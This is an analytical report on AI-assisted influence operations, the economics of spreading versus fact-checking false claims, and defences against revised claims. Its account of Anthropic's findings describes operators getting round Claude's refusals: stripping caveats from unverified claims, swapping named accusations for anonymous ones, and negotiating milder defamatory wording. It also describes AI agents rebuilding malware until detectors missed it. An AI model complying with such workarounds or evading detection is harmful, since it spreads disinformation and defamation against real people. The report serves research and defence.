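The campaign continued after it was exposed. The third report in CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* series recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes since September 2024. The fakes impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. The operators used more AI-generated material and spread to Bluesky and TikTok. They concentrated on politics and elections in Ukraine, France and Germany, and later in Poland and Moldova. In *Operation Overload*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) followed the Bluesky branch in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. The operators posed as moderately well-known people, from political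 candidates to university staff, who did not yet have Bluesky accounts.

Overload's operators changed its tools, platforms and subjects after investigators exposed it, but it is hard to tell whether they did so because of the exposure. The subjects followed the news, as they would in any such campaign, and Bluesky was attractive because many names there were unclaimed. These changes also weren't revisions of refuted claims. Overload has little reason to revise a claim after a debunk, since its operators asked for the debunk.

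### Fact-checkers learned to ignore it

Some of the fact-checkers targeted by Operation Overload adapted better than the operation did. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that fact-checkers in south-east Europe kept receiving the emails but were no longer overloaded by them. Staff at the Croatian site Faktograf took the first few for genuine inquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups appeared. The emails took up working time at Raskrinkavanje, in Montenegro, but never disrupted the newsroom as a whole. Fact-checkers warned one another, learned to recognise the messages and stopped answering them.

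The emails were easy to recognise because they hardly changed. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian site Raskrikavanje described them as "a pretty stereotypical bot job", always in English and full of links and words such as "scandal" and "shock". If the operators had been watching newsrooms' reactions closely, they would probably have changed this template first. Either they weren't, or they cared more about the number of emails than about the replies.

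This account comes from a few newsrooms in a well-connected community that were judging their own resilience. Jordi Ilić of Faktograf pointed out that the campaign also targets journalists who may not realise they are dealing with manipulation. The newsrooms' account is compatible with CheckFirst's large totals, because CheckFirst counted the emails sent and SEE Check asked how much time they took.

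### What GoLaxy did and what it advertised

Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe something much closer to an adaptive system. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discuss them in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*, an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune first published in The New York Times. According to the documents, GoLaxy's software continually mines social media, builds a psychological profile of each target, and has AI personas engage people with messages that adapt in real time and avoid detection. The product is called the "Smart Propaganda System", according to the description of a podcast by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

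The strongest evidence of real use concerns Hong Kong. According to the essay, GoLaxy went through 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts and identified thousands of participants and opinion leaders in the debate over the 2020 national security law. It then used fake profiles to "correct" statements that it considered lies, so it was responding to opponents' claims as a kind of fact-checker. But if the work dates from 2020, as Lawfare's description suggests, the replies cannot have come from AI personas of the kind that the documents advertise, because neither ChatGPT nor the DeepSeek model that GoLaxy's public platform now uses existed yet.

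The evidence on Taiwan is weaker. Before the 2024 election, GoLaxy suggested ways to undermine the governing party and recommended bot networks, but this advice does not show that anyone ran the system. Goldstein and Benson think the company most likely also supplied information on political debate in Taiwan.

GoLaxy says it provides business intelligence. It denies building a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan, and being under the authority of any government body. Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that it could not independently verify the documents, which were not yet public. Goldstein and Benson have since released them in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can examine the wording, but the release does not establish that the events took place. The essay acknowledges that the documents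 contain no specific examples of the personas' conversations. The Hong Kong profiles are therefore a disputed allegation of human-directed activity, and the real-time personas are a sales claim.

### What operators ask AI models to do

Reports by AI companies are better evidence of current practice, because the companies can read the requests that operators send to their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used its Claude models, all of which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Where it rates them, it uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, a single community on one platform, to Category Six. The table shows six of the nine operations.

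| Operation | Work that software did | Decisions that people made | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote stories in fixed batches and queued videos for YouTube | Set-up, subjects and tone | Three |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Wrote from stored instructions, with no person directing each session | A committee approved content | Two |
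| About 70 fake news sites, run by a French advertising agency | Rewrote real news with a slant for each audience | The political line, which varied with the client | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Ran about 1,000 fake accounts and rewrote news | Targets and numbers of artificial views | Two |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Drafted scripts, posts and contracts on request | Topics and talking points | Four |
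| Fake grassroots tweets in Kenya | Drafted tweets in batches of 50 | Topics, messages and hashtags | One |

The Bangladeshi operation came closest to running by itself, and Anthropic calls it semi-autonomous. A single person used 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. But the operation did not adapt to fact-checks, because its upload script scheduled videos a month or more ahead, before the latest fact-checks were published.

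In the other operations, people did more themselves and usually chose the message. In Kenya, the operator supplied drafts and talking points, and used the model mainly to produce more text and make it sound natural. Members of the Iranian opposition network relied on shared files of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, which they updated over time. They were probably adapting to moderation, but people made these updates, which concerned how to word and distribute posts.

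OpenAI's reports show much the same division of labour. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre aimed at Latin America, and its local employees apparently believed it was genuine. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

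This was therefore a good opportunity to see how operators with access to a model respond to a fact-check. But they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, so its reach did not depend on a model writing most of the campaign.

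The Iranian operators placed articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026), they used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real outlets published. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, judged that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

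Earlier reports suggest the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that operators typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and for help with their work reports. Software that manages interactions could be part of an adaptive system, but it doesn't choose or revise claims.

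### Has anyone asked a model to get around a fact-check?

None of the nine cases in Anthropic's report includes a request to answer a published fact-check or to rewrite a claim so that the fact-check no longer applies. In the nearest example, from Russian state media, an operator had Claude produce claims that it flagged as unverified, then told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The caveats were in effect a verdict before publication, and the operator had them removed without changing the claims.

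In two other cases, operators changed their text after an AI model refused a request. One operator asked Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. When Claude refused, the operator switched to a story based on anonymous sources. In the Malaysian operation, the model identified one document as material for political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording to pursue the same goal.

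The Central African case resembles the move from version 1 of the library story to version 2, because a vaguer accusation replaced a specific one that had met resistance. It is a clear example of human revision, but the resistance came from the writing tool, not a fact-checker, and the original version had not been published. Only the AI company could see both versions. Similar revisions after a fact-check may be common among people who write their own text, but nobody would have a record of their reasoning.

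Other operators have responded to exposure without changing their claims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community whose "sovereignty index" praised Russia. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The institute replied with a heated statement disputing press coverage of the findings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute, and the website continued to list UNICEF as one.

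When platforms and AI companies remove accounts, operators usually come back under other names or with other tools. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier and that returned with videos made using other companies' AI. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites a Ukrainian study reporting that duplicates of sanctioned Russian Telegram channels carry identical content under altered names. Adapting to removal requires no change to the claims, because banning a channel does not refute what it published.

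### The Texas video

A false claim can also spread widely before anyone fact-checks it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos.

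The next morning, Google's Gemini, its AI Overview search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked about it. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes this to a "data void", in which a claim is so new that a chatbot may find no authoritative source on it. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter.

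The models probably found the claim through web search, since a day is too short for it to have entered their training data. Operators can therefore benefit from chatbots without doing anything to influence them, and Brandt says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting them. The episode is a real-world example of the credulity that Wan and colleagues measured in experiments, but not of revision, because there was no fact-check to respond to at the time.

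The accusation against Talarico closely resembled one that Storm-1516 made against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in the 2024 campaign. A fact-check of the Walz story does not cover Talarico, though it could help a reader recognise the pattern. Reusing the same kind of story against a new target is the closest Storm-1516 comes in this case to producing a variant, and the two versions are two years and an election apart.

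### More output, uncertain influence

Whether all this affects public opinion is disputed. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes how generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out many steps of a task itself, are changing influence operations. Its examples include Iranian propagandists who drafted their campaign doctrine with Claude and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to write articles. In DiResta's account, AI increases both the quantity and quality of output and gives a small team capacities that once required a staffed office. But the article leaves open whether the campaigns change opinion.

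Others doubt that AI has improved the quality of influence operations. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in the Graphika report *Cheap Tricks*, write that researchers had expected AI to make operations more sophisticated, but that the documented change was mostly an increase in speed and scale. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, a study of a Russia-linked site that adopted AI, note that laboratory results had supported the worry about AI propaganda in principle, but its usefulness in a working campaign had remained hard to establish.

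The limited reach of the documented cases partly supports the doubters. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement. One operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages with hardly any visible response. The widest genuine reach came through state media, including FM radio and global television, which already had an audience before AI. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert chatbot persuasion barely changed opinions, which suggests that an operation could reach many people without persuading them.

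However, these operations are not representative. AI companies often catch an operation while people are still building it, so some had no chance to find an audience. Larger operations can get far more views. Vlahčević Lisinski cites a NewsGuard count of 34 false claims about France and Germany that Storm-1516 published from January 2025, which together drew 274 million views, or about eight million per claim. One person can account for several views, though, and the figure does not show how many viewers believed the claims.

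Fact-checkers are seeing more AI fakes. *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British charity Full Fact, puts them at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. To judge how much these fakes matter, Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* reports that 94 of them created a substantively false or misleading impression, but only 46 had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, abuse, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had very limited potential or none.

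The 46 is a judgement about what could happen, based on a published model of how false information causes harm, not a count of harms that occurred. The items were not a random sample, so the 41% may not hold for AI fakes in general. The study rates individual items, so it does not show whether the makers of a fake changed it after a fact-check.

### Is there a complete loop anywhere?

Each step of an adaptive system exists separately. The Bangladeshi operator automated writing and publishing. The Malaysian platform had dashboards that tracked likes and views for each target, although Anthropic could not verify the figures, some of which were in the millions. In laboratory studies, programs revise claims in response to a checker's verdicts or reasons. No documented influence operation uses a program that reads a fact-check of its own claim, revises the claim and publishes the result without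 a person. Even the seven-day health campaign that Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe does not do all of this.

A loop of this kind exists for malicious software. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its tools. When they had, the agents modified and rebuilt the tools until nothing detected them. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. This shows that a state-linked group can already build and run a detect-and-revise loop on real targets.

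The same group would find it harder to automate revisions in response to fact-checks. A security product quickly gives a clear result, and a rebuilt program either still works or doesn't. A fact-check may take days or never come, and its reasons are in ordinary prose. After each revision, an automated system would also have to judge whether the new claim still supports the narrative and whether people believe it. The laboratory studies show that current models can attempt all of this, so the difficulty is probably less in writing the revisions than in getting a reliable signal of success.

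The lack of a documented case is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because AI companies can report only on the use of their own models. Vlahčević Lisinski cites an OpenAI finding from October 2025 that Russian-linked actors were using the Chinese model DeepSeek. An operator who runs a downloaded open model on private computers leaves no prompts for any company to read. Outsiders would see only the posts, and could not tell from them whether a program or a person had revised the claim.

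Operators may not have needed to revise their claims in response to fact-checks. Overload wanted to be fact-checked, the International Burke Institute ignored UNICEF's denial, and Storm-1516 could more easily make a new accusation about a new candidate than repair the old one.

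## Who gains when generating text becomes cheap, the spreader or the checker?

Cheap text generation helps a spreader most when every post makes a new claim, because someone has to research each claim separately. It helps much less when the posts only reword one claim, since a single fact-check can cover thousands of versions if software matches them to it. The spreader still has to pay for accounts and attract an audience, which cheap text does little to make easier.

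### What text cost in 2023

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) compared the cost of posts that people write themselves with the cost of posts that a language model drafts and a person approves. The labour figures come from reporting on Russian operations, whose workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a post written by hand cost about $0.44.

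Using a model saves money whenever

(w/(αL) + IC) × 1/p < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, so w/L is the cost of a handwritten post. A person can review a draft α times faster than they can write a post. IC is the model's cost per draft, and p is the share of drafts that are good enough to use. The left side is divided by p because the operator also pays for the drafts it rejects.

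At the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker who earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time costs about 36 cents per post. Reviewing a model's draft is six times faster than writing a post, so each draft costs 6 cents of labour plus about 1 cent for the model. If only one draft in four is usable, a published post costs 28 cents, which is still cheaper than writing it by hand.

Musser ran this comparison 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. On average, the model began to save money when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. A highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70%. With 75% of drafts usable, a campaign of ten million posts saved about $3 million, but possibly as little as $430,000 or as much as $9.4 million.

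These figures are now out of date. In 2023, OpenAI charged about 0.24 cents for a 40-token post from GPT-4 (a token is a word or part of one). In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paid 0.13 cents for an entire news article from the cheapest of seven recent models. But even if drafts were free, Musser's threshold would fall only from about 25% to about 20% at the same wages, because most of the cost was paying a person to review the drafts.

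Dropping the reviewer saves far more. Musser thought most operators would keep one because a campaign usually needs consistent posts of decent quality, but the semi-autonomous Bangladeshi operation suggests that some now work without one.

Musser also examined whether AI companies could deter propagandists by detecting them and closing their accounts. Each closure adds between half an hour and two hours to the operator's work. If the only alternative is writing by hand, a company that catches about 4% of outputs can eliminate the savings from using its model. If the operator can download an open model, which nobody can monitor, they will switch to it as soon as the closures add more to their costs than the open model's lower quality would.

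Musser's estimates of the cost that monitoring can still impose on a campaign when an open model is available are inconsistent. For ten million posts, one estimate is under $250,000 when the open model is 90% as good as the monitored one, while another is $740,000 even though the two models are closer in quality. Both are far below the roughly $3 million that monitoring could impose if no open model existed. The calculation also omits the benefit of letting companies discover and publicise operations, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

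### What each side pays

Musser modelled only the spreader's content costs, and noted that maintaining a large set of fake accounts is often more expensive than writing the posts. A model of who gains from cheap text would also have to include the cost of those accounts and the checker's costs.

Suppose the spreader publishes n variants. Each costs g to write and a to post, including the fake account, so the spreader pays n(g + a). The checker pays Fk + mn, where F is the cost of one fact-check, k is the number of distinct claims among the variants, and m is the cost of matching one post to an existing fact-check.

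The table uses invented but plausible figures: 10,000 variants, $0.10 to post each one, $500 per fact-check and $0.001 per match.

| | Text costs $2 per variant | Text costs $0.002 per variant |
|---|---|---|
| Spreader's total | $21,000 | $1,020 |
| Checker's total, 1 distinct claim | $510 | $510 |
| Checker's total, 50 distinct claims | $25,010 | $25,010 |
| Number of distinct claims at which both pay the same | about 42 | about 2 |

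The last row comes from setting the two totals equal, which gives k = n(g + a − m)/F. Dividing by n gives the break-even share of new claims, which applies to a campaign of any size. With expensive text, the checker pays more than the spreader once about one variant in 240 is a new claim. With cheap text, the threshold falls to about one in 5,000.

If all 10,000 posts reword the claim that the council voted to sell the library, the checker can refute them all with the same minutes, and pays $510 however cheap text becomes. If the posts accuse fifty different councils, someone has to read fifty sets of minutes. Inventing a claim with a language model costs about the same as rewording one, so a spreader who pays for text has little financial reason to only reword claims.

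Further drops in the price of text would make little difference to the spreader. Posting accounts for $1,000 of the $1,020 the spreader spends, so free text would save only $20.

The model assumes that matching works, which is optimistic when someone has changed names or moved the claim into a picture. It also counts matching only for the spreader's own posts, but a platform has to search everyone's. At a tenth of a cent each, searching the 12.8 million Bluesky posts that Arora and colleagues used would cost $12,800, although that one search could serve every fact-check in the collection. Equal spending also doesn't mean the two sides are evenly matched, since a state agency may be willing to spend ten times as much as a small charity if the campaign achieves what it wants.

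### What accounts and fact-checks really cost

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past a platform's text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the average price worldwide was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok. Telegram cost $0.89 and WhatsApp $1.02. Prices also depend on the country where the account is registered. Across platforms, a verification cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buying one requires photo ID.

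The cheapest accounts often don't work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. At the average American price and a 21% success rate, a buyer would pay about $1.24 per working account if the vendor charges for failures.

Demand also seems to affect prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of Telegram accounts rose by an average of 12% and that of WhatsApp accounts by 15%. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so an influence operation needs local numbers. The researchers found no similar rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another.

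An account can publish more than one post, so a is the price of the account divided by the number of posts it publishes. If an X account lasts for only one post, a is $0.10, as in the invented example, and if it lasts for ten, a is about $0.01. For comparison, a 2022 study that the Cambridge team cites found that ten euros bought about 200 fake comments, or roughly five euro cents each.

The cost of a fact-check is harder to find, but payments from platforms give a rough idea. Poynter (2019) reported that Facebook had paid Full Fact $171,800 for 96 fact-checks so far that year, or about $1,790 each. Recent payments look lower. Full Fact's *Funding* page lists £342,712 from Meta's programme in 2025, an amount that depends on how much checking the charity does. Full Fact (2026) counted just over 643 fact-checks in 2025. If all of them were for Meta, it paid about £530 each, or roughly $700.

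The true payment per check is probably higher, because Full Fact also checks politicians' claims for its own website. Full Fact (2025) reported checking more than 2,750 cases for Meta since January 2019, or about 430 a year. At that rate, the 2025 payment would be closer to £800 per case. The payment may also be less than the full cost of a check, since donors may cover part of the work.

The next table repeats the calculation with these prices, again using 10,000 variants and a tenth of a cent per match, with F set at $700. The price for handwritten text is Musser's $0.44 per post. The middle columns show the spreader's total cost, and the last two show the number of distinct claims at which the checker's total cost equals the spreader's.

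| Cost of posting | Spreader, handwritten | Spreader, machine-written | Break-even, handwritten | Break-even, machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.02 (WhatsApp, one message per account) | $14,600 | $10,220 | about 21 | about 15 |
| $0.10 (X, one post per account) | $5,400 | $1,020 | about 8 | about 1.4 |
| $0.01 (X, ten posts per account) | $4,500 | $120 | about 6 | about 0.2 |

Cheap text changed less than the first example implied, because propagandists already cost little to hire. On X, with one post per account, the break-even point falls from about 8 claims to between 1 and 2, instead of from 42 to 2.

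How much cheap text generation matters depends on the cost of posting. Where accounts are expensive, machine-written text cuts the spreader's costs by less than a third. Where accounts are cheap and last for ten posts, the whole campaign costs $120, less than a single fact-check. This is why defences that raise the cost of posting get so much attention.

CheckFirst counted about 250 fact-checks and debunks of Operation Overload's fakes, which would have cost about $175,000 at $700 each. Some were probably short or covered several fakes at once, so the real total may be much lower, but the operation also took up the time of newsrooms that published nothing.

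### Who pays for the checking

Fact-checkers can't simply spend more when the number of false claims rises. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 74.5% of organisations had a budget below $500,000 for 2025, and 14.2% had less than $20,000. At $700 per check and with no other expenses, $500,000 would pay for about 700 checks a year and $20,000 for fewer than 30. More than a third of the organisations cut staff in 2025, and fewer organisations covered each survey topic than in 2024.

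The number of fact-checks published worldwide seems to be falling slightly. The Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines recognise fact-checks, in the first five months of 2025, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024. The 2025 count averages roughly 7,600 a month across all the organisations that use the tag. One of the operations in Anthropic's report published more articles in total than that monthly average, though many of them may have repeated the same claims.

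Platforms pay for much fact-checking and can afford to pay for more. Popular Information's *The facts about Facebook's fact-checking program* reported that Facebook's programme in the United States cost it an estimated $2 million in 2019, or 0.003% of its revenue. Payments have since become less secure. Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of fact-checkers' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% a year earlier. The Wire's *Meta to Slash Fees of Fact-Checking Partners in India by Upto 50%* reported that Meta planned to cut its fees to Indian partners by between a third and a half. Lower fees reduce the number of fact-checks an organisation can afford, since they don't make each one cheaper to produce.

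### Checking also gets cheaper

Software can lower F, and Huang and colleagues measured by how much. They asked seven language models to write 5,880 misinformation articles on 60 topics, some invented and some distorted from real news. An AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, then checked the articles the models agreed to write. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 169 for the cheapest, Grok-4.1-Fast.

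The figure of 169 compares the cost of checking an article with the cost of writing it alone. If the spreader also pays ten cents for an account to post the article, checking it costs only about twice as much as spreading it.

If automated checking always worked, it would greatly change the earlier calculation. Suppose each of the 10,000 posts is an article making a different false claim. Writing and posting them would cost about $1,145, and checking them all with the agent would cost about $1,790. Checking them with human fact-checkers, at $700 per claim, would cost $7 million.

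However, an 18-cent automated check may not reach the right verdict. If people had to take over 1% of the articles, those 100 fact-checks would cost $70,000, nearly 40 times as much as all the automated checks. Whether the spreader or the checker gains therefore depends mainly on the share of claims that software can't settle.

Machine-written falsehoods can be hard to disprove. The fabricated articles often combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with invented experts and contacts. An agent that can search only the public web may find nothing about an invented official's supposed statement, and only the institution can confirm that the person doesn't exist. Version 2 of the library story, about a planned sale, is hard to disprove for the same reason.

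With distorted news, a checker has to find the few changed details among many accurate ones. After one method of rewriting, the agent still found support for 82.7% of the claims in the distorted articles, compared with about 96% in the originals.

Huang and colleagues also scored each article on five scales: how checkable its claims were, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources looked, how closely it resembled real journalism, and how much effort checking it would take. A language model assigned the scores, using instructions the researchers had tuned against human ratings of 100 articles. The methods that most reliably got models to write misinformation did not always produce the articles that looked hardest to check. Counting only how often a model complies would therefore miss part of the burden on checkers.

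The scores describe how an article looks to someone deciding what to check first, and the study did not time human fact-checkers. The scores are somewhat related to real difficulty, since the agent more often found too little evidence for articles that scored high on effort. The models did not revise their articles after a check, so the study measures the effort involved in new claims but not how that effort changes over several rounds.

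The price of an automated check will probably keep falling, but more slowly than the price of text. Search fees made up almost two-thirds of the 17.86 cents, and cheaper language models would reduce only the rest. Fact-checkers are also adopting the tools unevenly. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% had built AI into their work and 48.9% named high costs as a difficulty. Only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead in their work within three years.

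### Verification that takes seconds

Another way to shift the balance is to make genuine information quicker to verify. *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare* (Luberisse, 2025) proposes measuring this with the verification cost asymmetry, which is the average work one group needs to check a set of claims divided by the average work another group needs to check the same claims. One group has special tools and the other doesn't, so the ratio doesn't measure the gap between writing and checking.

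With this tool, an organisation that publishes a claim records the sources behind it, computes a digital fingerprint of each, and signs the whole bundle. A reader's app then checks the signature and a few randomly chosen links between the claim and its sources. The publisher does the slow work once, and each reader can run the check in a few taps.

Luberisse reports an experiment in which 240 people judged health claims under time pressure. Those with bundles were as accurate as those without and took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 15.7. The headline ratio of 25 to 1 is much weaker evidence because it comes from an imaginary government report, with three steps assumed for readers who have the tool and about 75 for readers who don't. The random checks offer limited protection by themselves. By the paper's formula, three checks can leave up to a one-in-eight chance of missing a problem.

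A bundle shows where information came from and whether anyone has altered it, but a signed claim can still be false. If the council signed its minutes, a reader could quickly spot a forged set that recorded a vote on the library. The signature wouldn't help against the claim that the council is planning a sale, because that claim doesn't rely on any document. The proposal could therefore reduce the work of dealing with impersonation, as in Overload's fakes, much more than the work of dealing with vague accusations. Luberisse also acknowledges assuming an attacker with fixed abilities, while real attackers adapt.

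### Is supply the problem?

These calculations matter less if attention, rather than the supply of false claims, limits how far misinformation spreads, as Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They say that false stories were already easy to produce and find, and that most went unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These people usually have strong partisan views or little trust in institutions, and they already have all the false stories they want. More supply would raise consumption only if some demand were unmet.

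Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that better-written misinformation wouldn't change much, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see it. Reliable outlets can also use AI to make their news more appealing. Because misleading content is much rarer, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. The evidence comes mostly from rich democracies, and they accept that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

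Later evidence gives them some support. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections. Full Fact's experience also fits. Some of its hardest problems are what it calls "zombie" claims, which keep returning after corrections and don't need new wording to survive. One example confuses the number of people on the National Health Service waiting list with the number of cases.

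The cost model supports part of the argument. Once text is nearly free, the spreader spends almost all their money on reaching people, which is the bottleneck that Simon, Altay and Mercier describe.

But one of their premises is that demand for misinformation is easy to satisfy, because the content of a story matters less than the broad narrative it supports. If that is right, a spreader can replace a refuted claim with a different one without losing the audience. People may read the same total amount of misinformation while fact-checkers have more distinct claims to check.

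A false claim can also cost checkers money even if few people see it. Fact-checkers can in principle ignore claims that hardly anyone has seen, and the newsrooms that stopped answering Overload's emails did something similar. But a check is most useful before a claim spreads, when nobody knows which ones will. Full Fact suspected that AI was involved in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. This shows that AI fakes now take up more of its time, but the public may not be seeing more misinformation, since the fakes may have replaced cruder ones.

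In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea of chatbots that form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". Researchers have since tested something close to it. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to ordinary life than the debates Hackenburg and colleagues ran, and its results fit the sceptical view better.

The limit on attention also applies less directly to software. When a rumour is too new to have reliable coverage, as with the Texas video, a few cheap pages might be enough to shape a chatbot's answer, without the thousands of accounts that take up most of a spreader's budget on social media. The claim still reaches only people who ask about it, so demand still matters. No published study seems to have estimated what this route costs.

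## Which defences hold up against a claim that keeps changing?

Defences that don't depend on a claim's wording, such as closing accounts, slowing down sharing and teaching people to recognise manipulation, hold up best when the claim is revised, but their measured effects are mostly small. Labels and notes have larger effects on the posts that carry them, but many are never attached to the next version of the claim. Retrained detectors keep some of their gains against a new rewriter, though nobody seems to have tested how long those gains last once the rewriter starts adjusting too.

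### Answering what the versions have in common

A fact-checker can try to refute the part of a claim that survives each revision, which they can find by splitting every version into its simplest assertions. In version 1 of the library story, these are that the council voted, that it did so on 3 March and that the vote was to sell the library. In version 2, they are that a plan exists and that the plan is to sell. Version 3 suggests that someone asked the council to rule out a sale and that it refused. The date, the vote and the plan each appear in only one version, but the idea that the council wants to sell is in all three.

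The minutes of 3 March address only the first version of the claim. Suppose the council has also adopted a budget that funds the library for the next three years, and its leader will rule out a sale on the record. A fact-check that reports all of this would still apply to versions 2 and 3. It would take longer to write, but it would reduce the number of distinct claims in the cost model. If it costs three times as much as an ordinary fact-check, it saves money once it replaces more than three of them.

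Software can do some of the splitting. Wei and colleagues describe systems in which several language models divide the work of breaking down a claim, finding evidence and challenging weak reasoning, though one model's error can spread to the others. They also describe training methods that teach a detector to treat a claim and its rewritten version alike. These methods help with rewording, but version 2 of the library story is a different claim, so it would be a mistake to treat it like version 1.

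No published experiment seems to have tested whether fact-checking the claim that all versions share protects people against later versions better than fact-checking the first version. The indirect evidence is fairly encouraging. In the pandemic surveys, refuting the bioweapon story also lowered belief in the related story of a laboratory cover-up. In the chatbot experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief in a general statement of a conspiracy theory fell almost as much as belief in the specific version the chatbot had answered.

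The main weakness of targeting what all versions of a claim share is that this may be the one part nobody can refute, as with the claim that some laboratory released the coronavirus. Broader shared claims are also closer to political opinion, and a fact-checker who rules on whether a council "is running down public services" will struggle to show that the verdict rests on evidence. The best target is probably the most specific assertion that all the versions share. A spreader can still abandon it, for example by no longer claiming that the council is selling the library and instead accusing it of cutting the library's opening hours.

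### Teaching people the techniques in advance

Prebunking means warning people about misinformation before they see it. One form teaches common manipulation techniques, such as fake experts or false choices, instead of answering particular claims. Hause Lin, a researcher quoted in Glauser (2026), *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, argues that nobody can anticipate all the content people will produce, but that helping people spot propaganda tactics can reduce its influence.

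The effects are modest. In the playbook experiment, a full briefing lowered belief in false claims only slightly. In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the idea outside the laboratory by running short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube ads. Viewers' ability to recognise a technique rose by about 5% on average. They answered one question within a day of seeing the video, so the result does not show whether they later believed or shared fewer false posts.

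The effect also has to be renewed. Maertens and colleagues (2021) studied people who had played an online game about running a fake news operation. Players were still better at judging fake news three months later if they were retested regularly. Without retests, the benefit faded over about two months. The retests seem to have worked as reminders, which a platform could imitate by repeating its videos.

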